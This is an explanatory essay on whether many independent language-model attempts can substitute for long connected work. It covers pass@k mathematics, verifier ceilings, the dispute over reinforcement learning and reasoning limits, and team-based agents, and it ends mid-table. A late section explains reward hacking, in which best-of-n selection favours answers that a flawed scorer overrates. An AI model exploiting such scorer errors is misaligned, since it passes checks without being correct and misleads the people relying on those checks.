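# Can massive parallel sampling replace long work on one problem?

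## What would it mean to replace depth with breadth?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Running the same model twice on the same problem will therefore usually produce two different answers. One simple strategy is to run the model on a problem hundreds or thousands of times, check all the answers, and keep one that passes.

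Researchers disagree about how far massive parallel sampling can replace long, connected work on a problem, the kind a mathematician does over several years. They often describe this as a question of breadth versus depth, where breadth means making many attempts that don't build on one another and depth means doing work in which later steps use the results of earlier ones.

### Attempts, verifiers and teams

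An attempt is one run of a model on a problem, from the prompt to a proposed answer. It can be a page of reasoning or hours of work by an agent, a model that acts over many steps and uses tools such as code and search. Sampling is independent when no attempt has access to any of the others.

Replacing depth with breadth means making many attempts and then finding a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage from precision. Coverage is the share of a set of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. A closely related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Precision is how often one can identify the correct attempt among the others. A model with excellent coverage can still be useless if nobody can tell its one right answer from its 999 wrong ones.

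Telling right answers from wrong ones requires a verifier, which is anything that judges a proposed answer, such as a test suite for code, a second model trained to give scores, or a laboratory experiment. In best-of-n sampling, the model makes n attempts and the one the verifier scores highest is kept. Without a verifier, people often use a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. That works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

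Mathematics has an unusually good verifier, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, which is a proof written in a language such as Lean. Formal proofs also let people divide the work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small chunks, solve them bit by bit and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) counts such objective checking among the main reasons AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and so unevenly elsewhere.

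Attempts can depend on one another. In sequential refinement, the model makes each new attempt with the earlier ones, or criticism of them, in its context. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues trained a model to do this on chains of wrong answers that ended in a right one. The model sometimes changed a correct answer into an incorrect one, so they used a verifier to choose among all the answers in the chain instead of taking the last.

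In coordinated parallel work, many agents work at once and share results. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested a minimal version in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, using identical agents with no manager or assigned roles, and a shared directory where they logged findings, failures and scores. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, against 2.2% for the best of five isolated agents, and it took 33 isolated agents to match the team. In one game, all 64 agents that worked alone failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of trials. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as five isolated agents, and all of their successes came from four of the 25 games. Still, the gap is large enough that "parallel" is too loose a word for both kinds of work. If 10,000 agents solve a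 problem while sharing results, that doesn't show that 10,000 isolated attempts could solve it.

### A budget of 1,000 hours

Suppose someone has 1,000 hours of machine time to spend on one problem. Here are three ways to spend it.

| Plan | Time on the clock | Longest stretch of work that builds on itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate one-hour attempts, all at once | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| One continuous effort | 1,000 hours, about six weeks | 1,000 hours |
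| 100 workers who pool their notes every hour | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Which is best depends on the problem, and two invented problems show how much.

The first case is a problem that needs one odd idea. Anyone who has the idea can finish within an hour, and each fresh attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of having it. At least one of a thousand separate attempts will then succeed about 86% of the time. The continuous effort might do as well if it keeps producing new ideas, but it will do much worse if it settles on a plausible idea in the first hour and works on that for the other 999. Pooling notes carries a similar risk, because all 100 workers can adopt the same attractive but wrong idea. Park and colleagues guarded against this by telling each agent to claim a distinct approach at the start and to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

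Suppose instead that a problem has ten steps, each of which needs the result of the one before and takes a full hour even when it goes well. A worker who has all the earlier steps has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the next one in any given hour. Each separate attempt ends at step one or sooner, so adding a million more would change nothing. The continuous effort needs about 20 hours per step, so it finishes in around 200 hours with most of the budget unspent. The pooled team has a better than 99% chance that at least one of its 100 workers finds the current step in any given hour, so it has about a 94% chance of completing all ten steps in ten hours. It uses far more machine time than the continuous effort but finishes about twenty times sooner.

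The team's figure rests on the assumption that the workers can recognise a correct step when one of them posts it. If they can't, they may build nine steps on top of an error.

The continuous effort also tacitly assumes that the worker will still be making progress in hour 900. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods. Some turn extra computing into better results only up to the largest amount the model used per task in training, while others keep improving past that point. Tillman calls the second ability "compute extrapolation", and thinks it is fairly recent and that AI companies are still learning to master it. Continuous work for 1,000 hours was never much of an option for a model without it, which is probably part of why independent sampling looked so attractive in 2024.

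### Three meanings of depth

People who say that breadth cannot replace depth may have any of three things in mind.

One meaning of depth is a long unbroken chain of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (March 2026) uses this sense when it classes a method as sequential if later computations depend on earlier ones, as in a long reasoning trace, and as parallel if the computations run independently. It lengthens the trace crudely, by blocking the model's attempts to stop thinking and adding the word "Wait". Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) measure depth in the same sense, as the number of tokens a model may use on each chain, and compare it with the number of independent chains. On their task of working out which points in a network are connected, lengthening very short chains has an exponential advantage over adding more of them.

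Depth can also mean carrying results from one attempt to the next. A later attempt starts with a lemma, a piece of code or a list of dead ends from an earlier one. Different workers can make the attempts, and each attempt can be short. Coordinated parallel work has this kind of depth, as did the team of 100 above, even though it looks like breadth from outside.

In its most demanding sense, depth means years of learning that change the worker. A mathematician who spends a decade on a problem develops habits and instincts, many of which she could not write down. Current models mostly lack this kind of learning. In the interview *Terence Tao*, published by March 2026, Tao told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, "You run a new session and it's forgotten what it just did." At best, he added, the work becomes a minute fraction of the training data for the next model.

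The distinction between carrying results forward and changing the worker is less clear than it looks, though. In the same interview, Tao recalled learning a trick when he was younger and finding six months later that he could not reconstruct the argument. He started writing such tricks down, which is partly how his blog began. Some of what looks like accumulated expertise in people is good notes, which agents can also keep.

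### The case for breadth

The standard argument for independent sampling comes from Brown and colleagues. If a model has any chance of writing a correct answer, it will eventually write one given enough attempts, and if a verifier can identify that answer, the model has in effect solved the problem. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43% with a single attempt. They note that the method is practical only if coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, improves within a feasible budget. Their evidence dates from 2024 and concerns problems that people had already solved.

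Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI (and is not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*), made a different argument on 17 September 2026. He told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that models do better the longer they think, but that at some point the wait becomes intolerable: "You don't want to sit around for three years waiting for a response." His remedy is to put a team on the problem, as companies do. He conceded that a team is less efficient than a single agent, since no member has all the context. The occasion was that 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel calculated that the 130 billion tokens they used correspond to about 4,000 years of one person thinking full time.

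Noam Brown claims that using more agents can speed up work, with a tradeoff, provided that the agents cooperate. This leaves open whether isolated attempts would have done the same. A month later, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) questioned even the claim about cooperating agents, doubting that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

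Patel has also offered a historical argument for breadth. In the Tao interview he proposed that Johannes Kepler behaved much like a language model set to be very random. Kepler spent some twenty years trying out relationships between planetary orbits, musical harmonies and geometric solids. Most were worthless, but one was the third law of planetary motion, and he could check his guesses against the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. Tao largely agreed, but insisted that checking has to keep pace with guessing. Brahe's data were ten times more precise than any before, and Kepler needed that precision. The story supports combining low-effort guesses with strict checks, but it is a poor argument for *independent* guesses, because one man made all of them and he found the elliptical orbits by working for years on the failure of his earlier theory.

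### The case for depth

Patel also raised the best-known challenge to breadth. He had asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that have memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, when a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much surely would have. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the question in February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). In 2023 Cowen had quipped that the models probably had made discoveries but nobody had asked for them; by 2025 he was less sure. In an essay of 2 June 2025, quoted in New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025), Patel wrote that it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs". He blamed the models' lack of fundamental capabilities, above all the ability to learn on the job.

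The essayist Gwern Branwen took up Patel's question in *LLM Daydreaming*, which was out by July 2025. Branwen compares a model to a person with amnesia, because its internal settings stay fixed after training, and notes that no known human amnesiac of that kind has produced a major novelty. The comparison is limited, since human amnesiacs have not had flawless notes and thousands of colleagues. Models also think only when prompted, whereas a researcher's mind keeps working in the background. Branwen proposes a "day-dreaming loop" in which the system draws two random items from its memory, one model looks for a link between them, and another judges whether the link is interesting. The good links go back into memory for use in further combinations. Almost all the combinations would be useless, and Branwen guesses that the process might multiply costs by up to twenty.

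That remedy relies mostly on breadth. The loop makes a vast number of attempts that each take little compute and could run in parallel, and its only depth comes from saving the successful ones. Branwen complains that models never learn, but the proposal would need only a memory that lasts beyond each attempt.

Researchers on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while answering rather than during training, have a more technical argument. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (September 2026) grants that parallel sampling is an efficient way to improve answers, but argues that once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computing, so progress stalls at any practical budget. It concludes that more of the computing has to go into individual answers. Among the works it cites in support is *Large Language Monkeys*, in which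 Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rises by roughly equal amounts each time the number of attempts is multiplied by the same factor. That result can be used to argue for breadth, because coverage keeps rising, or for depth, because each new gain takes many more attempts than the last.

Patel has since changed his mind about discoveries. On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalled his question to Amodei and wrote that in mathematics, where answers can be checked, models now make the kind of connection he had found missing, and have settled hundreds of important questions through such connections. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that the models' lack of basic learning abilities impairs their work, and said of GPT-6: "It can solve Millennium Prize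 problems, but it can't be my video editor." The two positions are consistent, but together they undo the original inference that the absence of discoveries was a symptom of the inability to learn, because in mathematics models made discoveries despite that inability. Branwen's argument from amnesia has the same problem.

### Breadth and depth as complements

Tao said of AI systems in the interview, "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth, human experts at least." By breadth he meant covering many problems, not making many attempts at one. He was answering Patel's point that once models reach a given level, they can tackle every problem at that level simultaneously, which no human expert can do. Tao agreed and suggested that science should reorganise around this breadth, with AI systems mapping out whole fields and making the easy observations while human experts work on the "islands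 of difficulty" that remain. He hoped this would eventually provide both breadth and depth.

He said the models could not build on partial results. He compared them to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, in a dark mountain range full of walls of unknown height. The machines clear some low walls that nobody had climbed, but they cannot jump part of the way, find a handhold, stay there, pull others up and jump again. He said systematic studies found a success rate of perhaps 1% or 2% on any given problem, and that the successes looked impressive because people reported the winners.

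Tao's later statements are much more positive about what the models can do. In August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) set aside the argument over capabilities, assumed they would arrive, and asked what mathematical research is for. By 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) was presenting a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, that models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". In his October slides, he goes further, saying that enough computing can produce solutions to many open problems that mathematicians had thought difficult, and that the person typing the prompt increasingly often needs no special expertise. But he adds that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved, even after massive spending on computation.

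## How fast does the chance of success grow with more attempts?

The case for independent sampling rests on the claim that a model with any chance of writing a correct answer will eventually write one. How many attempts that takes depends only on p, the probability that a single attempt is correct.

### One problem

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one is correct is

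$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose p is 0.001. A thousand attempts contain one correct answer on average, but some batches contain several and others none, so the chance of at least one is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600. For any small p, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts. With far fewer attempts than that, each extra attempt adds a nearly constant amount to the chance of success (ten attempts give 1%, a hundred give 9.5%). Beyond 3,000 attempts, every further 3,000 cuts the chance of failure by a factor of about 20. All this assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer when it appears.

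Nobody knows p in advance. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to make n attempts, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula in place of p. On average this gives too low a figure, because underestimating p raises the computed failure rate by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard fix in 2021, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Imagine drawing k of the n recorded attempts at random, and ask how likely it is that all of them are wrong:

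$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 ways to draw five attempts miss both correct ones. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 78%, whereas the naive method gives 67%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, but it works only for k up to n.

### Why average coverage follows a power law

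Across a whole set of problems, progress is much slower than the formula for one problem suggests. Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Once most problems are solved, this quantity is close to the share still unsolved. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is surprising, because failure on each problem should fall exponentially. In data from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition maths problems, failure on each problem did fall exponentially, but the average across problems still followed a power law.

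This happens because problems differ in difficulty. If p is the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem, then after k attempts the model has solved nearly every problem with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is approximately C·p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b).

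*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) contains a compact version of the exact calculation. Average failure is the integral of (1 − p)^k over the distribution of p. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and substituting z = kp gives

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \approx C\int_0^\infty p^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty z^{b-1}e^{-z}\,dz = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant once b is fixed. If every value of p is equally common, b is 1 and average failure is exactly 1/(k + 1).

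The exponent b determines how many more attempts it takes to halve the unsolved share. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the number of attempts must be multiplied by 2^(1/b), which is a factor of 2 when b is 1, 16 when b is 0.25 and about 1,000 when b is 0.1.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage implies a power law in the density of very hard problems. So the curve depends on which problems are in the benchmark as well as on the model. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers the case where very hard problems are so rare that average failure falls faster than any power of k. For example, if the hardest problem in a set had a p of 0.01, the chance that a thousand attempts at it would all fail is less than 1 in 20,000.

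A single open problem has no benchmark to average over, but uncertainty about its p has the same effect as a spread of difficulties. Suppose every value of p is considered equally likely at the start, which is generous for a famous conjecture. After 1,000 failures, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attempts will succeed. If the initial beliefs are instead concentrated near zero with b = 0.25, the chance is about 16%. In both cases, keeping the same chance of success after more failures requires each new batch to be as large as all previous attempts combined.

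### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, using models that are now long out of date. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's chance of solving a problem rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On competition maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on the same kind of problem. The Pythia-160M result may overstate its ability, because Brown and colleagues checked only final answers and a very weak model may well guess short numerical answers.

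When coverage was plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A sideways shift on a logarithmic scale multiplies the number of attempts, so a stronger model behaves like a weaker one from the same family given a fixed multiple of as many attempts. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the real software bugs described earlier, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% and cost 3.6 times as much.

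Later work found the same general shape. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a power law on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but the slope was steeper for models trained with more compute, so those models gained more from repeated attempts at these exercises.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested four models on seven sets of problems with up to 128 attempts. Most problems reached their best accuracy early, and a minority of hard ones accounted for the later gains. Even with a perfect verifier, the average problem needed only 3% to 37% of the attempts that maximised accuracy on the whole set. (Their definition assigns a budget of one attempt to any problem that the model never solves, which pulls those percentages down.)

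Few people can run 10,000 attempts at every problem, so they run fewer and extrapolate, usually by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this method predicts poorly. A power law may hold only when k, the number of attempts, is large, so a line fitted at small k can capture a term that later becomes irrelevant. The points on the curve also come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent. Their alternative fits a distribution to the difficulties of the problems and uses more of the attempts on the hard ones. It was much more accurate on data with 10,000 attempts per problem.

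Even a better fitting method cannot predict how much more attempts would help from only one attempt per problem. Suppose a model tries each of many problems once and solves 10%. If every problem has a p of 0.1, fifty attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. If instead a tenth of the problems have a p of 1 and the rest have a p of 0, more attempts would add nothing. These cases look the same after one attempt per problem, no matter how many problems are tested, but a second attempt at each would distinguish them.

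Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general version. With n attempts per problem, the success counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but except in special cases they don't determine coverage beyond n attempts, however many problems there are. Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data to test how tightly 16 attempts per problem would constrain the failure rate after 1,000. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on competition maths, the highest failure rate that fits the counts is more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrows to about 3%. This supports modest extrapolation on a benchmark, but a forecast for a million attempts based on a few hundred depends mostly on an assumption about problems the model has never solved.

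### Problems that stay at zero

Coverage cannot exceed the share of problems on which p is greater than zero. In principle that share could be 100%, but sampling software often discards the least likely tokens at each step and cuts off attempts that run too long, so p can be exactly zero. p can also be positive but too small to be useful, as when a solution needs many unlikely steps in a row.

All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training data contained too little code. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model, also failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems, according to Singh and Singh. By the 3/p rule, 10,000 straight failures are good evidence that p is below about 3 in 10,000. But they aren't enough to distinguish a p of one in a million from a p of zero.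 That difference matters because a large company can make several million attempts at a problem it cares about.

The gains from repeated sampling may level off sooner for scientific ideas than for programming exercises. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), which trains models to generate scientific hypotheses, treats a hypothesis as needing both the right inspiration and the right way of developing it. If either is unlikely, the chance of getting both in one attempt can be close to zero. Brute-force sampling did level off in the paper's experiments. Its method looks for the inspiration first and then makes repeated attempts to develop it.

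### Attempts that resemble one another

Models also repeat themselves. In the best-known example, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic (5%) remained. Each batch added fewer new ideas than the one before, so the total levelled off.

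Answers to maths problems show the same concentration. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 problems. The median effective number of distinct answers, a measure that gives little weight to rare answers, was about 13.

For one model and one fixed prompt, dependence between attempts is not a reason to think the pass@k formula exaggerates the chance of success. *MOOSE-Star* suggests something like the opposite when it notes that correlation between samples can make the effective number of attempts smaller than the nominal one.

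Attempts at the same problem can look alike and still be independent, just as throws of a loaded die are independent even if it shows a six nine times in ten. Bay and Yearick tested for independence by comparing five separate sessions on the same problems. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007.

So the formula still holds, and p already reflects how similar the attempts are. A model that tries the same few ideas in nearly all its attempts has a high p on problems where one of them works and a very low p on problems where none does. This repetition is one reason so many problems have a p near zero.

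Attempts are dependent when they share something that varies from batch to batch, such as a plan chosen at the start. Suppose there are two plausible plans, one that can't succeed and one that gives each attempt a 0.002 chance of success. Picking one plan at random and using it for 3,000 attempts succeeds about 50% of the time. Splitting the 3,000 attempts evenly between the plans succeeds about 95% of the time, although the average chance per attempt is 0.001 either way. This is the reason for spreading attempts over different prompts, plans and models.

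It is less clear how much variety these methods add in practice. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which nine different models acted as judges, and their errors overlapped so much that they were worth only about two independent votes. Another option is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* on a model whose outputs had become less varied in training. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below that of the model before that training.

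### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

That experiment was part of a larger dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and its successful attempts are made more probable. The training reliably raises pass@1. Yue and colleagues asked whether it also lets the model solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) could not solve even with many attempts.

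The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The researchers concluded that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise the chance of success at every number of attempts.

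If they are right, this kind of training lets a model solve in one attempt problems that used to take it dozens. The trained model would also gain less from further sampling.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and a second model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to k = 1,024 on two years of problems from AIME, an American maths competition, but showed no improvement on Minerva.

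Yue and colleagues had anticipated the concern about lucky guesses and checked the reasoning by hand on some of the hardest problems. Among those the base model solved, it produced at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems. These samples are small, and the judge in the reply was a model that can make mistakes. But guessing is a poor explanation for the crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

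In another reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the crossover but dispute what it implies. They note that training typically makes about eight attempts per problem. If even one in eight succeeds, pass@256 is practically 1, so further training on that problem cannot raise it and can only narrow the model's range of solutions. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of problems stopped being solvable, so the average fell.

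They then designed a method that concentrates training on problems with no successes. The table compares its pass@k results, in per cent, with those of GRPO, a standard training method, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Problems | Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | New method | 9.9 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
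| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 | New method | 75.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, and on two other sets the new method matched or barely beat the base model at k = 256. Still, the results suggest that the shrinkage comes largely from how people train these models and is not inherent in reinforcement learning.

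Other work also suggests this. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows a model's range and can widen it later, once the most probable tokens have stabilised and the updates start to favour promising but unlikely ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for several model families. However, in its method a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher, as in distillation.

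*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports the cleanest apparent counterexample, which involves mazes. A base model that handles images and text solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of those with two turns. The paper concludes that the base model could not solve them with any number of attempts. But 512 failures on a maze show only that the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 0.6%. If training had raised that chance from one in a thousand to one in ten, the results would look the same, and on Yue and colleagues' account that would count as easier sampling of something the model could already do.

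Whether the base model could already produce the solution matters less to someone with a fixed number of attempts than it does in the dispute. In either case, raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from one in a million to one in ten cuts the attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from about 3 million to 29.

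## What happens when the check on answers is imperfect?

A right answer among the attempts is useful only if a verifier can pick it out, and most verifiers also accept some wrong answers. On a hard problem, wrong answers may outnumber right ones by thousands to one, so even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can accept more wrong answers than right ones.

### The ceiling on accepted answers

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, the verifier accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, and the search stops at the first accepted answer. One attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability ps and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects it, and the next attempt faces the same odds as before. So the first accepted answer is right with probability

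$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

however many attempts it takes to get there. If p is 0.001, s is 1 and f is 0.01, this comes to 9%. On average, a thousand attempts produce one accepted right answer and about ten accepted wrong ones. If f is one in a million, the figure is 99.9%.

The table gives the ceiling for a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | f = 1 in 100 | f = 1 in 10,000 | f = 1 in a million |
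|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

The verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f. Accepted answers are mostly right only if f is below ps. This is a problem for massive sampling, because people need it most when p is tiny, and f must then be tiny too. Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, a verifier that rejects half of the right answers only doubles the number of attempts needed.

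In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows that the success rate after n attempts is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one answer. False acceptances lower the success probability by at most n × f. With 20 attempts and an f of 0.001, that limit is two percentage points, so a mediocre verifier can be good enough when there are few attempts.

Statisticians have the same problem with significance tests. As *The Certainty Bound* (2026) points out, if one in ten of the hypotheses in a field is true and the false-positive rate is 5%, at most 69% of positive results are true, no matter how large the samples are.

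When p is unknown, an accepted answer is less likely to be right the more attempts it took to get one, because a long wait suggests a hard problem. If p is known, the number of attempts makes no difference. Suppose half of a set of problems have a p of 0.5 and half have a p of 0.001, and the check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones (s = 1, f = 0.01). An answer accepted on the first attempt almost certainly belongs to an easy problem and is right 97% of the time. An answer first accepted on attempt 21 almost certainly belongs to a hard problem and is right about 9% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in real data. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed.

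### Resampling code until the tests pass

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling for computer programs. As the verifier, they used the original tests for HumanEval and for MBPP, a similar set of short exercises. Those tests miss many bugs, so they used far more thorough tests, written later by other researchers, to judge which programs were actually correct. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 attempts per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

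The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests included no decimals. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. More attempts can't close that gap, because they only produce more passing programs that are just as likely to be wrong.

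Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop sampling. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. At that penalty, submitting an accepted answer raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right, and for most problems still unsolved after a few attempts, it isn't that likely. At lower penalties, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed. They also found that much of the effect came from a subset of exercises with poor tests.

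Iyengar's findings look like the opposite of those of Stroebl and colleagues, but both can hold because they measure different things. Iyengar measures f, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. On HumanEval, only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, against 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder to catch. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time (invented figures), the formula would give ceilings of 88% and 97%. On problems where the strong model is also nearly always wrong, its higher f would lower its ceiling, and a test suite that was strict enough for an older model may be too lax for a newer, stronger one.

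### Why picking the highest score can make things worse

When an imperfect verifier only accepts or rejects answers, accuracy plateaus as the number of attempts grows. In best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring answer, accuracy can fall as n grows.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and the scorer gives each of them 0.9. It gives most wrong answers a low score, but gives one wrong answer in a thousand a perfect 1.0. With ten attempts, the top-scoring answer is right 96.5% of the time. With 5,000 attempts, at least one of the overrated answers has almost certainly turned up, so the top-scoring answer is right only 3% of the time. Researchers call this selection of the scorer's mistakes over-optimisation or reward hacking.

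Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out the theory for learned scorers, which are models trained to predict how good an answer is. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the best achievable result by at most roughly

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's own answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. (If right answers have total probability p, C is 1/p.) The first term shrinks as more attempts bring in good answers, but the second grows because more attempts also bring in unusual answers on which the scorer may be badly wrong. The best n is therefore finite, roughly (C/ε)^(2/3). The sum of the two terms is an upper limit on the loss, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow with the square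 root of n.

A better selection method doesn't fully solve this, because for any method there are provably cases where the shortfall is at least a quarter of √(Cε²). For a scorer that only marks answers right or wrong, ε² is its error rate, so guaranteeing good results requires an error rate well below p. The accept-or-reject ceiling leads to nearly the same requirement.

In practice, the quality of the scorer matters a lot. Huang and colleagues compared the best of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small model, with a single answer from the same model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH).

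| Scorer | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +3.3 |
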